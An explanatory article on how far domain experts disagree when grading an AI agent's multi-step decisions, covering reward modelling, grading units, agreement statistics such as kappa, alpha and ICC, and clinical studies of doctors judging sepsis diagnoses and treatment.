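# Disagreement among domain experts when grading multi-step agent decisions

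## What experts grade when an agent acts in steps

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, choosing each one based on the results of earlier ones. One agent may search records, issue refunds and send emails to settle a customer's complaint; another may recommend drug doses for a hospital patient through the day. Developers often ask domain experts (people with professional training in the task, such as doctors, lawyers or engineers) to grade an agent's decisions. They use the grades to measure how well the agent acts and to train it. Both uses become difficult when two qualified people grade the same sequence of decisions differently.

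### From a grade to a training signal

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program finds out by trial and error which actions pay off. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, explains it with a thermostat. The thermostat reads the room temperature and turns the heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that says which action to take in each situation, for instance "on below 70°F, off otherwise". One reading with one decision is a step, and the whole run of readings, decisions and results is a trajectory. Training starts from a policy that flips the heater more or less at random and, over many runs, shifts it towards whatever collects more reward. If r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the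 quantity to maximise is their expected sum,

R = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T,

though many systems also apply a discount, so that a reward soon counts for more than the same reward later.

Sepsis treatment is a harder case. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood vessels widen and leak, and blood pressure falls. Doctors raise the pressure with fluids through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the vessels. They have to reconsider both every few hours because the benefit of a dose of fluid often fades within an hour, while surplus fluid builds up in the tissues and causes harm (McMullan and Silversides, 2026, *Fluids in sepsis*).

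Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, describe this problem in the same terms as the thermostat example. Each step lasts four hours. The situation is a summary of the patient's measurements and treatments so far. The action combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 options. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is positive if the patient survives and negative if not. The six decisions in a day allow 25⁶, or about 244 million, sequences of treatment, and a survival reward does not directly show which of the six helped.

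Expert grades can supply a reward where the world supplies none, or supplies it too late. The obstacle is quantity, since training may need rewards for far more trajectories than any group of experts could read. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, dealt with this by training a second model to stand in for the human judges. Their graders were not specialists, and the tasks were video games and simulated robots, but the procedure carries over. The policy produces some trajectories. People look at pairs of short clips from them and say which clip is better. A reward model then learns to assign rewards that account for those choices, and the policy trains against the rewards it predicts. The cycle repeats, with new clips going to the human judges as the policy changes. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the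 model's probability that a person prefers the first is

P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Two clips with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward clip a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its predictions until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Where experts give marks out of ten instead of choosing between clips, the fit can be simpler, because the model learns to output a number close to the mark.

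The grades influence the agent only through the reward model's predictions, and a standard reward model predicts a single number for each trajectory. If five experts give a trajectory five different marks, the developer must decide what the model should learn to predict. The developer can take a vote or an average, have the experts or another judge resolve the disagreement, use the full spread of marks as the target, or train a separate reward model for each expert.

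### The unit of grading

A developer who wants experts to grade an agent first has to decide what they will grade. Ordinary chatbot training offers little choice. As Lambert points out, one prompt and one reply usually make up the entire episode, so the outcome, the step and the trajectory are nearly the same. An agent acts in several steps, so these three differ, and the developer has at least five options.

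An expert can grade only the outcome, such as whether the patient lived, the contract was sound, or the bridge design passed its checks. These grades appeal largely because they are relatively easy to collect. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), which proposes a way to score an agent's intermediate steps, describes outcome supervision as coarse and late, and notes that it can reward a trajectory full of errors that happens to end well. Grading only the outcome will also mark down some good doctors. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) that patients with sepsis can do badly even when every decision was the best one available.

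An expert who grades the whole trajectory reads everything the agent did and gives it one mark, or a few. The expert can then credit sound decisions that ended badly, but has to weigh a lot at once. Sivaraman and colleagues contrast treatment with diagnosis, which people often model as a single judgement with a known or agreed answer. To judge a treatment decision, a clinician has to consider how earlier treatments produced the patient's present state and how later ones might alter the result. An overall mark combines all of that, so the developer can't tell from it which decision earned or lost the points.

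The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes process-level reward models, which score individual steps, from outcome-level ones, which score only the final response. A step may be a stage of reasoning, a use of a tool or a turn in a dialogue. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had annotators with degrees in computer science label 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories from agents that looked up facts, browsed the web and handled service requests. The annotators gave a step +1 if it was correct and moved the task forward, 0 if it was reasonable but made little difference (such as trying a valid link when the page was down), and −1 if it was wrong or harmful.

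A step that follows from an earlier mistake is hard to grade. Suppose an agent misreads a blood pressure at noon and, because of the misreading, raises the vasopressor at four o'clock. One grader may call the second decision sound given what the agent believed, while another may call it wrong given the patient's true condition. Under Fan and colleagues' rule, every step that depends on an error gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. The rule makes labels more consistent by choosing one of two defensible readings for the graders, so their agreement under it is weak evidence of how they would have graded without it.

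The fourth option is comparison, in which the expert sees two trajectories, or a section of each, and picks the better one. Experts don't have to decide what a score of 7 means, and a harsh grader can still rank two trajectories in the same order as a lenient one. But the choice alone doesn't show how much better one trajectory is, or whether both are good or both are dangerous.

The last option breaks the judgement into a rubric, a written list of criteria that the grader checks one at a time. According to *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the items should draw on expert guidance, be possible to judge separately and be weighted by importance, and some should be negative items that name errors to penalise. A sepsis rubric might give three points for rechecking the patient soon after the first fluids and take away five for continuing fluids once the lungs show signs of overload. The verdicts must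 then be combined into one number. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) say the common approach is to add up the points for the criteria that the output satisfies. They propose instead to treat the pattern of verdicts as evidence about an underlying quality, much as exam statisticians infer ability from a pattern of right and wrong answers. Their method assumes that all the criteria reflect the same quality. Experts who agree on every verdict may still dispute that assumption, the weights or the choice of items, in which case the disagreement has moved from grading to writing the rubric.

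### Five experts and three plans

In an invented example, five intensive-care experts read the record of one patient with sepsis and grade three treatment plans from 0 to 10, where 10 is best. Each plan is a trajectory, and each expert gives it a single overall mark.

| Plan | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fluids first | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| B: early vasopressor | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
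| C: moderate amounts of both | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Experts 1, 2 and 3 rank plan A first, C second and B last. Experts 4 and 5 rank them in the opposite order. No expert ranks C first, and none scores it below 5. Expert 1 scores A two points above C, while Expert 4 scores C four points above A. If the experts had only chosen between A and C, these two would have counted as one choice for each plan, and the difference in the strength of their preferences would have been lost.

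Which plan should an agent trained on these grades prefer?

### A slip, an assumed fact, a standard

Much depends on why Experts 4 and 5 gave Plan A a 1. At least three quite different things could produce that number.

Expert 4's grade could be a slip. The expert may have read 500 millilitres as 5,000, taken 1 for the top of the scale, or missed a line while grading the plan at the end of a long shift. A grade is a slip if the expert would withdraw it on seeing the mistake. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such errors in their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however obvious the choice, so the predicted probability of a preference never rises above 95%. That is a sensible allowance for stray errors, whose effect tends to shrink as more grades are collected, but it does not describe well two experts who would choose B over A every time they were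 asked.

The experts could instead be picturing different patients. Suppose the record doesn't mention the patient's heart. Experts 1 to 3 assume it is healthy, while Experts 4 and 5, who see many patients with heart failure, assume it may not cope with the extra volume. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest either a liberal or a restrictive use of fluids when a patient's circulation remains poor after the initial fluids, depending on factors such as heart failure and whether the hospital has monitored beds for patients on vasopressors. A grader who can't find these facts in the record has to assume them. Facts can also be lost when a developer condenses a long history. Gottesman and colleagues ask whether a summary should include the last dose of a vasopressor, the cumulative dose or every dose, and an expert who sees only the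 last dose has to guess the rest. The remedy is to state the missing fact and ask the experts to grade again. If the 1 becomes a 7, the disagreement was about the patient's condition rather than the treatment.

Expert 4 may also keep the score of 1 because, having read the plan correctly and accepted the same facts as everyone else, they still think that giving so much fluid before trying a vasopressor is bad care. In that case the graders differ in their standards, meaning what they count as good practice and which risks they think are worth running. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), a study of psychiatrists grading chatbot replies, makes a similar distinction. It separates measurement error, which better rubrics or training might reduce, from differences between evaluators' frameworks. These frameworks are the mental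 models and ways of deciding that clinicians build up from guidelines, professional experience and their own lives.

Disagreements caused by slips or different assumed facts are resolvable, because they disappear once the graders correct the mistake or share the missing information. A difference in standards is irresolvable only in that more detail about the case won't remove it; an expert may still be argued out of a standard. Some disagreements don't fit neatly into either group. Research could in principle show whether early vasopressors save more lives than generous fluids. But SCCM suggests fluids first, then a vasopressor if low blood pressure persists, and rates the certainty of the evidence for this suggestion as very low. Experts who weigh such thin evidence differently disagree about a fact that nobody can give them, so anyone collecting their grades faces the same problem as with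 a difference in standards.

The table doesn't show which of the three explanations is correct. Carelessness is the least likely, because two experts would have had to independently give Plan A a 1 by mistake when they meant to give it a high mark. But a shared assumption about the patient's heart would produce the same grades as a shared conviction about fluids. To tell these two apart, someone would have to fill in the record and ask Experts 4 and 5 to grade Plan A again.

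## How agreement between graders is measured

A small table of fifteen marks is enough to show where the five experts disagree, but a developer with marks for hundreds of trajectories needs a statistic. Several are in common use, and the same grades can come out near 0.9 on one and near 0.5 on another. A reported figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which statistic it is and whether it describes one grader or the average of a panel.

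### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of cases to which two graders give the same grade. It is easy to understand, but some of the matches will be luck. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, compare this with flipping two coins at once, which will match about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

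κ = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_c is the agreement expected if each grader kept the same overall pass rate but assigned passes at random. Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

Kowalska and colleagues use grades from two veterinary eye specialists who examined the same 60 dogs and judged whether each dog's left eye was sound enough for breeding. They also constructed a balanced version of the data, with the same number of disagreements but far more failing grades.

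| | Both pass | Only Examiner 1 passes | Only Examiner 2 passes | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced grades (made up) | 27 | 6 | 1 | 26 |
| Lopsided grades (real) | 52 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

In the balanced set the examiners agree on 27 + 26 = 53 of the 60 eyes, so p_o = 0.883. Examiner 1 passes 33 eyes and Examiner 2 passes 28. At random, they would both pass (33/60) × (28/60) = 0.257 of the eyes and both fail (27/60) × (32/60) = 0.240 of them, so p_c = 0.497. Then

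κ = (0.883 − 0.497) / (1 − 0.497) = 0.77.

In the real grades the examiners also agree on 53 of 60, so p_o is unchanged. But Examiner 1 passes 58 eyes and Examiner 2 passes 53. Two people who pass nearly everything will match most of the time without looking: p_c = (58/60) × (53/60) + (2/60) × (7/60) = 0.858, and

κ = (0.883 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858) = 0.18.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Between them, the examiners failed eight eyes, but they agreed on only one of those fails. Kowalska and colleagues put agreement at 94% on passes and 22% on fails. Whether the paradox is a fault in kappa depends on what the grades are for. Someone who wants to use them to catch bad cases should take the kappa of 0.18 seriously.

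*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* also sets out an objection to kappa, which is that p_c comes from a model in which graders guess every time. Two experts may pass 95% of cases because 95% of cases deserve it, but their kappa score doesn't reflect that judgement. One proposed repair, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, is 2p_o − 1, which gives 0.77 for both rows of the table. However, it assumes that passes and fails are equally common, and in the real grades they plainly aren't. The table itself is the most useful thing to publish, since readers can work out any of these figures from it.

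Kowalska and colleagues point out that two examiners can misread the guidelines in the same way, so a high kappa is not evidence that the grades are correct. They also call the usual verbal labels for kappa, such as "slight" or "almost perfect", somewhat arbitrary.

### Scales, panels and missing grades

Plain kappa counts an 8 against a 7 as a disagreement just as bad as an 8 against a 1. Weighted kappa attaches a penalty to each pair of grades:

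κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij o_ij) / (Σ w_ij e_ij)

In this formula, o_ij is the share of cases that got grade i from one grader and j from the other, e_ij is the share expected by chance, and w_ij is the penalty, which is zero when the grades match. A common penalty is the square of the difference between the grades, so grades of 8 and 7 get a penalty of 1, and grades of 8 and 1 get a penalty of 49. The choice of penalty changes the result, so a paper that reports a weighted kappa needs to name its weights.

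Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more graders. Observed agreement is the share of grader pairs who choose the same category, averaged over the cases, and chance agreement is calculated from how often the whole group uses each category. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), three language models sorted rubric criteria into factual, procedural and normative categories. Their observed agreement was 0.80, but chance agreement was 0.65 because most criteria were placed in the normative category. Fleiss' kappa was therefore (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.43.

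Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of the family. It works with any number of graders, with cases that some graders skipped, and with categories, ranks or numerical marks. It compares the observed disagreement D_o with the disagreement D_e to expect if the marks had nothing to do with the cases:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

For numerical marks like those of the five experts, disagreement is the squared gap between two marks. Of the ten possible pairs of experts, six differ by 7 points on Plan A and four don't differ at all, so the average squared gap is 29.4. The same calculation gives 15 for Plan B and 0.6 for Plan C, and D_o is the average of the three, 15. Two marks drawn from all fifteen, regardless of plan, have an average squared gap of 13.1. Alpha is therefore 1 − 15/13.1, or about −0.15. A negative alpha means that two experts' marks for the same plan are further apart, on average,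 than two marks picked at random from all the plans. Jafari and colleagues got a negative alpha for some of their psychiatrists' grades.

### One grader's reliability and a panel's

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, starts from a different idea. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write each mark as a sum:

mark = overall average + case effect + grader effect + noise

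The case effect is how much better or worse than average this case is. The grader effect is how lenient or harsh this grader is in general. Noise is everything left over. Each part has a variance, a measure of how widely it spreads, and ICC(2,1) is the share that belongs to the cases:

ICC(2,1) = σ²_case / (σ²_case + σ²_grader + σ²_noise)

Suppose that, for marks out of 100, the variance is 40 for cases, 10 for graders and 50 for the residual. ICC(2,1) is then 40/100 = 0.40. The "2" means that the graders are treated as a sample from a larger pool, and the "1" means that the ICC applies to a single grader's mark. If only the order of the cases matters, the grader variance can be left out of the denominator, which gives a "consistency" ICC of 40/90 = 0.44. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both ICCs when the gap between them is more than trivial, because the gap shows how much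 of the disagreement comes from some graders being stricter overall than others.

An ICC depends on the cases as much as on the graders. If the developer discards the obviously bad trajectories before the experts see them, the case variance might fall from 40 to 10. ICC(2,1) would then drop to 10/70 = 0.14, even though the experts grade exactly as before. In *Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), ten experts gave recordings of robots handling objects scores from 1 to 10, and their ICC(2,1) was high, at 0.88. The experts used a common rubric and knew whether the robot had completed its task, and 37.4% of the runs were failures. These conditions all help to increase the variance between cases and reduce disagreement between graders.

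ICC(2,k) is the reliability of the average of k graders. Averaging leaves the case variance alone and divides the rest by k, so with five graders the invented example becomes 40 / (40 + 60/5) = 0.77. The general rule is the Spearman-Brown formula, in which r is the reliability of one grader:

r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 0.40 and k = 5, the formula again gives 2.0 / 2.6 = 0.77. It also fits the results from Liu and colleagues, where a value of 0.88 for one expert implies the 0.99 they report for the average of ten.

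Averaging the ratings of a large enough panel can bring reliability close to 1, almost regardless of how reliable each rater is. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, 265 non-specialists rated six items for accuracy. One person's rating had a reliability of 0.31, while the group's average had a reliability of 0.99 on the consistency version of the measure.

The 0.99 means that another 265 people drawn from the same pool would produce nearly the same averages, even if they disagreed with each other or applied different standards. A large population of intensive-care experts might split like the five in the example, with 60% marking the three plans as Expert 1 does and 40% as Expert 4 does. One expert's mark would then have a reliability of about 0.02, because it depends far more on the grader than on the plan. The average of 500 such experts would have a reliability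 of about 0.90. The averages would settle near 6.0 for Plan B, 5.6 for C and 5.2 for A, although most of the experts would rank the plans in the opposite order. High reliability of an average shows that the panel was large enough to estimate the mix of opinion in its population, but not whether that mix is sensible to train on.

### A study with alphas near 0.5 and an ICC of 0.89

This explains most of a seemingly contradictory result in *Less Data Approximates More* (Ma, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which set out to test a measure of how steadily a language model's confidence in its answer builds as it reasons. Four experts independently rated 100 reasoning traces that a model had written while answering cybersecurity questions. They scored each trace from 0 to 2 on two criteria: Conclusion Support, which was whether the answer followed from the analysis before it, and Directional Consistency,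 which was whether the reasoning moved steadily towards the answer or reversed and contradicted itself.

| | Conclusion Support | Directional Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings at the top of the scale | 81% | 88% |
| Krippendorff's alpha (ordinal) | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| ICC(2,k), average of four experts | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Traces where all four were within one point | 96% | 97% |

The alphas measure how well individual experts' ratings agree, while the ICC of 0.89 measures the reliability of four experts' average rating. The Spearman-Brown formula converts 0.89 to about 0.67 for a single expert, which reduces the gap between the ICC and the alphas by more than half.

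The alphas are low because most ratings are at the top of the scale, as Ma and colleagues point out. If 88% of ratings are a 2, two experts who rated at random in that proportion would both give a 2 on 77% of traces. That leaves little room to do better than chance, and alpha falls sharply each time one expert departs from the common rating.

The rest of the gap probably comes from how the two statistics measure distance. In an ICC, the distance between 1 and 2 is half the distance between 0 and 2. In ordinal alpha, the distance between two ratings depends on how many of all the ratings lie between them. Since most ratings here are 2s, the step from 1 to 2 is long and the step from 0 to 1 is very short. Most of the experts' disagreements were by one point, and with so few ratings below 2, many of them must have been between 1 and 2, which ordinal alpha penalizes more heavily.

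So both figures can be true of the same ratings. The 0.89 supports comparing average scores between groups of traces, as Ma and colleagues did. The fifth of the traces with the lowest values on their measure scored about 0.3 points lower than the rest on both criteria. The 0.89 wouldn't support using the ratings of just one of the four experts as a reward.

When Ma and colleagues left out the expert who agreed least with the others, alpha for Directional Consistency rose from 0.51 to 0.68, while alpha for Conclusion Support rose only from 0.59 to 0.61. Much of the disagreement about direction therefore came from one person, which the overall alpha did not show. Neither alpha value shows whether that expert was careless or applied a different standard.

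### Splitting the disagreement into parts

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, extends the ICC's bookkeeping to more sources of variation. If several experts grade several cases on several rubric items, the total variance splits as

σ²_total = σ²_case + σ²_grader + σ²_item + σ²_residual

The item part arises because some criteria are harder to meet than others, whoever grades them, so it doesn't measure disagreement. The residual contains error and interactions, such as those between grader and case or item and case. A developer can use the sizes of the parts to decide what to spend money on. If the grader part is large, more graders will help, and if the item part is large, a longer rubric may help more.

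In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein name three kinds of variation that come from graders. Level noise is the difference in overall strictness between graders. Pattern noise is the difference in how graders react to particular cases, beyond their overall strictness. Occasion noise is one grader's inconsistency from day to day. In medicine, these ideas are older than their names. In *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025) found 14 relevant studies, but none discussed noise as such, so the reviewers had to match each study's findings to the definitions.

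In the table of three plans, Experts 1 to 3 give an average mark of 6 and Experts 4 and 5 give an average of 5, so the two groups are almost equally strict. The plans account for about 2% of the total squared spread in the fifteen marks, and the experts' strictness accounts for about 4%. The other 94% is residual, which here reflects different experts favoring different plans. Adding a point to every mark from Experts 4 and 5 would remove the level noise but not the disagreement about which plans are better.

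One grade per expert per plan can't show whether Expert 4 would give Plan A a 1 again next week, because the grade could reflect a stable dislike of the plan or just a bad afternoon. Liljequist and colleagues' model has the same limit, since it combines the interaction between grader and case with random error in a single noise term. Adding rubric items doesn't solve the problem, because a tired expert grades all of them while tired. To separate a stable opinion from random error, the same expert must grade the same case again after enough time to forget the first grade.

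Repeat grades make it possible to split the noise variance into its parts. In the earlier example, the variances were 40 for cases, 10 for graders and 50 for noise. If that 50 is really 30 of pattern noise and 20 of occasion noise, two marks by the same expert on the same case will have an average squared gap of 2 × 20 = 40, and two marks by different experts will have one of 2 × (10 + 30 + 20) = 120. Half the smaller figure is the occasion noise, and half the difference between the two figures is the grader variance plus the pattern noise. The split affects how best to spend a grading budget. The average of five marks from one expert has a reliability of 40 / (40 + 10 + 30 + 20/5) = 0.48, against 0.77 for one mark from each of five experts, because repeat marks from one person average out only the occasion noise.

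Borgohain and Mariathas split the variance in doctors' pass/fail grades of chatbot answers this way. They attribute 2.4% of it to the doctor, which they treat as level noise, and leave 81.8% in a residual, which they treat as pattern and occasion noise combined. They couldn't separate those two because no doctor graded the same case twice. Occasion noise could be large, since in a study they cite, pathologists who looked again at breast biopsies with atypia (abnormal but not cancerous cells) agreed with themselves only 53% of the time. But the residual also includes real differences between good and bad answers, so they are wrong to treat all of it as noise. Their model has terms for the doctor and the rubric criterion but none for the answer being graded.

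The word "noise" also suggests that there is a true grade and that experts who depart from it are wrong. That is reasonable for occasion noise, since nobody defends grading the same plan differently on different days. But pattern noise may not be error. If Experts 4 and 5 stand by their grades because they were trained to give vasopressors early, their view still counts as pattern noise.

### Steps and timing

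All the formulas so far assume that cases are independent, but steps within a trajectory are not. Kowalska and colleagues faced a small version of this problem with dogs' eyes. An examiner who has just seen one eye has a fair idea of what the other will look like, so treating the two as separate cases makes the estimate look more precise than it is. When the researchers pooled both eyes and allowed for the pairing, kappa was 0.60 with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.79.

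A trajectory can have dozens of steps, and they aren't independent of each other. A standard approximation is that n steps, in trajectories of m steps each, carry as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is how alike steps of the same trajectory are. If ρ were 0.3, Fan and colleagues' 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories would carry as much information as about 2,600 independent ones. Their rule for steps that follow from an error would push ρ up, because whether two graders agree on where the first error is will also determine whether they agree on the whole run of steps after it. The usual remedy is to compute the uncertainty by resampling whole trajectories instead of steps. It also helps to report agreement on one verdict per trajectory, such as whether it contains a serious error.

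Step grades also tend to be lopsided, because a competent agent makes few mistakes and most of its steps pass. Kappa on steps can therefore be low for the same reason it was low in the dog example.

Multi-step decisions are harder to compare than single answers because graders can agree on an error but place it at different steps. If two experts agree that the agent escalated treatment too late, but one flags step 7 and the other step 8, step-by-step matching records two disagreements. A tolerance window fixes this by counting two flags as a match if they are within a set distance of each other. The window's size should depend on the task, since an hour's delay in starting a vasopressor matters more than an hour's delay in answering a billing query. Fixed time steps already act as a crude window. With four-hour steps that begin at midnight, decisions at 4:10 and 7:50 count as simultaneous,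 but decisions at 7:50 and 8:10 do not.

Wider windows make chance agreement more likely. If each expert placed one flag at random among the 20 steps, the flags would coincide 5% of the time, fall within one step of each other 14.5% of the time, and fall within two steps 23.5% of the time. The chance term in kappa or alpha therefore has to use the same window as the observed agreement. One way to estimate it is to move each expert's flags to random positions many times and count how often they match.

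## How far clinicians agree when judging other clinicians' care

Researchers have often measured how well doctors agree when judging each other's work, and their results give a baseline for disagreement over AI agents' decisions. If infectious-disease specialists can't agree on whether a colleague chose the right antibiotic, disagreement over an agent's choice doesn't necessarily mean that the agent or the grading form is at fault. Published agreement figures range from about zero to 0.94, and much of that variation comes from which cases the researchers picked and what they asked about them.

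### Sepsis on paper and at the bedside

To judge the treatment of sepsis, a reviewer must decide whether the patient had it, and no single test settles that. A doctor has to decide whether there is an infection, whether organs are failing, and whether the infection is the cause. For *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016) sent five written cases to intensive care specialists and got complete answers from 94 doctors. The doctors classified each case as septic shock, severe sepsis (sepsis with failing organs, a category that newer definitions have dropped), sepsis, SIRS or none of these. SIRS, the systemic inflammatory response syndrome, is inflammation throughout the body that can occur without an infection.

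Fleiss' kappa for the 94 doctors across the five cases was 0.29. Most of that agreement came from one control case, a patient with bacteria in the blood who went into shock and died. Ninety of the doctors called it septic shock, and without that case kappa fell to 0.11. On the simpler question of whether a patient had at least severe sepsis, the doctors split 46 to 48 on two of the four unclear cases, and the published percentages for all four imply a kappa of only about 0.02.

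Ignorance of the definitions doesn't explain the split. The 45 doctors most confident in using them agreed no better than the rest (kappa 0.28). Rhee and colleagues also collected 172 explanations from doctors who had decided against severe sepsis or septic shock, and only one misstated the definition. In nearly half of the explanations, the doctor accepted the infection but judged the organ damage absent or too mild. In another 22%, the doctor accepted both but blamed the damage on something else. For one patient with heart failure, suspected pneumonia and shock, 32 doctors diagnosed septic shock and 28 chose "none of these". They had all read the same short account of the patient's whole hospital stay, so they had the same facts, though they may have filled gaps in the account differently.

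Agreement was better for real patients. *Physician agreement on the diagnosis of sepsis in the intensive care unit* (Lopansri, Miller and colleagues, 2019) covered 249 patients at seven US hospitals. It compared the treating doctor's diagnosis on admission with three later or more distant opinions. Each diagnosis was sepsis, SIRS or indeterminate.

| Compared with | What they had to go on | Kappa |
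|---|---|---|
| One study investigator | The early chart, without culture results | 0.64 |
| Two investigators, and a third if they disagreed | The relevant records at discharge | 0.58 |
| Three outside experts | A standard case summary and the investigators' verdict | 0.53 |

Differences in judgement explain only part of the fall in kappa. The later judges also had laboratory results that the treating doctor did not. A doctor who suspected sepsis on Monday and would have dropped the idea by Thursday counts as disagreeing with the experts, although both may have made the best judgement they could with the information they had.

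The two investigators who reviewed each record at discharge are easier to compare, because they worked independently and with the same information. They gave the same diagnosis for 93% of patients without a respiratory infection but only 67% of those with one. In eight cases, the third doctor, whose role was to break ties, agreed with neither.

*Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions* (Lindner, Schamoni et al., 2022), a study from Mannheim, Germany, seems to contradict these findings. It reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94 for sepsis diagnoses. Three senior doctors in a surgical intensive care unit rated 126 patients on a five-step scale, from neither SIRS nor sepsis up to septic shock, with two doctors rating each patient at the same time. The researchers gave no written or spoken instructions on how to assign the diagnosis, so a sharper definition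 can't explain the high agreement.

The design differed from Rhee's in other ways. The doctors were judging patients in their own unit, whom they could examine, and they shared colleagues, records and habits. The researchers interviewed six of the unit's senior doctors about the daily survey that the study grew out of, and four said the survey had led to more regular discussion of patients at shift changes. So two raters may sometimes have been repeating a diagnosis that the unit had already settled on.

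The mix of patients also raised agreement. Rhee and colleagues chose four unclear cases out of five, whereas the Mannheim survey covered whoever was in the unit, and 58% of its questionnaires over the year fell at either end of the scale. Large differences between cases raise agreement, as they do with the ICC. Lindner and colleagues concede that relying on one unit's local practice may have inflated their figure. Their figure is good evidence that a close team shares its working diagnoses, but weak evidence that outsiders would reach the same ones.

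### What caused the shock

Treatment for shock, in which blood pressure collapses and organs fail, depends on the cause. Fluids help a patient who has lost blood but can overload a failing heart. Janczewski, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-clinician diagnostic agreement of shock etiology*, studied 7,302 intensive-care patients with shock at nine hospitals in the US Midwest. They searched 35,411 clinical notes for nine categories of cause and compared what different clinicians had written about the same patient on the same day, rather than recruiting graders. For 18.2% of patients, the notes never fully agreed during the first days of shock.

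The method turns each note into a row of nine digits, one per cause, with a 1 if the note names that cause and a 0 if it doesn't. It then measures how similar the rows are. Two notes that name only sepsis score 1. If one names sepsis and the other names sepsis and heart failure, they score 1/√2, or 0.71, which doesn't count as complete agreement. That standard is strict, but a patient needed only one day of complete agreement to be counted in the other 81.8%. The measure also doesn't correct for chance, and clinicians can read each other's notes before writing their own.

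The patients without agreement had an average of 2.4 of the nine categories in their notes, compared with 1.2 for everyone else. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about how many things were wrong with a very sick person, rather than about conflicting explanations. These patients also died in hospital more often (41.5% compared with 27.6%). They had more severe organ failure and more other illnesses to begin with, so the disagreement may not have harmed them, but it was concentrated in the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

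### Was the treatment right?

A diagnosis at least has an answer somewhere in the patient's body. Whether a treatment was appropriate depends partly on the judge's standards.

Bystritsky, Gruenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Inter-rater reliability assessment of antibiotic prescription quality*, asked 13 reviewers at one US hospital to look up ten patients and say whether the evidence supported each one's antibiotics. Five reviewers were infectious-disease physicians, five were fellows (doctors training in that specialty) and three were pharmacists. Fleiss' kappa for their agreement was 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.51. Only one reviewer judged one patient's antibiotics to be supported, while all 13 judged that some other patients' were.

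Reviewers who had done this kind of audit before agreed less (kappa 0.15) than those who hadn't (0.30). Kappa was 0.46 among the fellows, 0.35 among the physicians and −0.07 among the pharmacists. I wouldn't use these figures to rank the professions or choose graders, because with ten patients and three pharmacists, one unusual reviewer can change the result substantially.

No doctor in these studies was asked to judge the same case twice, so much of their disagreement could be occasion noise. In *A computed tomography based survey study* (Pieroh, Hohmann and colleagues, 2022), by contrast, 13 surgeons looked at scans of the same 60 patients three times and decided each time whether to operate. The patients had fragility fractures of the pelvis, which occur when weakened bone breaks under little force. The rounds were at least two weeks apart, and the surgeons had no access to their earlier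 answers. The overall kappa was 0.54 between decisions by the same surgeon and 0.42 between surgeons.

The paper's more detailed figures are higher for agreement both within and between surgeons. The thirteen surgeons' kappas for agreement with their own earlier decisions average 0.69, and agreement between surgeons within any one round was 0.52 to 0.55. The gap is small in both sets of figures. If chance agreement is about the same in both comparisons, surgeons contradicted their own earlier decisions two-thirds to four-fifths as often as they contradicted a colleague. On that assumption, most of the apparent disagreement between surgeons came from individual surgeons' inconsistency.

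Consistency varied widely around the average, from 0.49 for the least consistent surgeon to 0.95 for the most consistent. Trainees matched their own earlier decisions nearly as well as experienced surgeons did (0.51 against 0.58), but they agreed with each other much less than experienced surgeons did (0.31 against 0.51).

Some of the inconsistency may come from the task, because the surgeons saw scans but no clinical information. For the type of fracture that divided them most, the published recommendation is to base the decision on how well the patient can move, which a scan doesn't show. A surgeon who has to guess this may guess differently two weeks later. Inconsistency caused by missing information can therefore look like carelessness, and repeat grades alone won't distinguish the two.

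### Preventable deaths and malpractice claims

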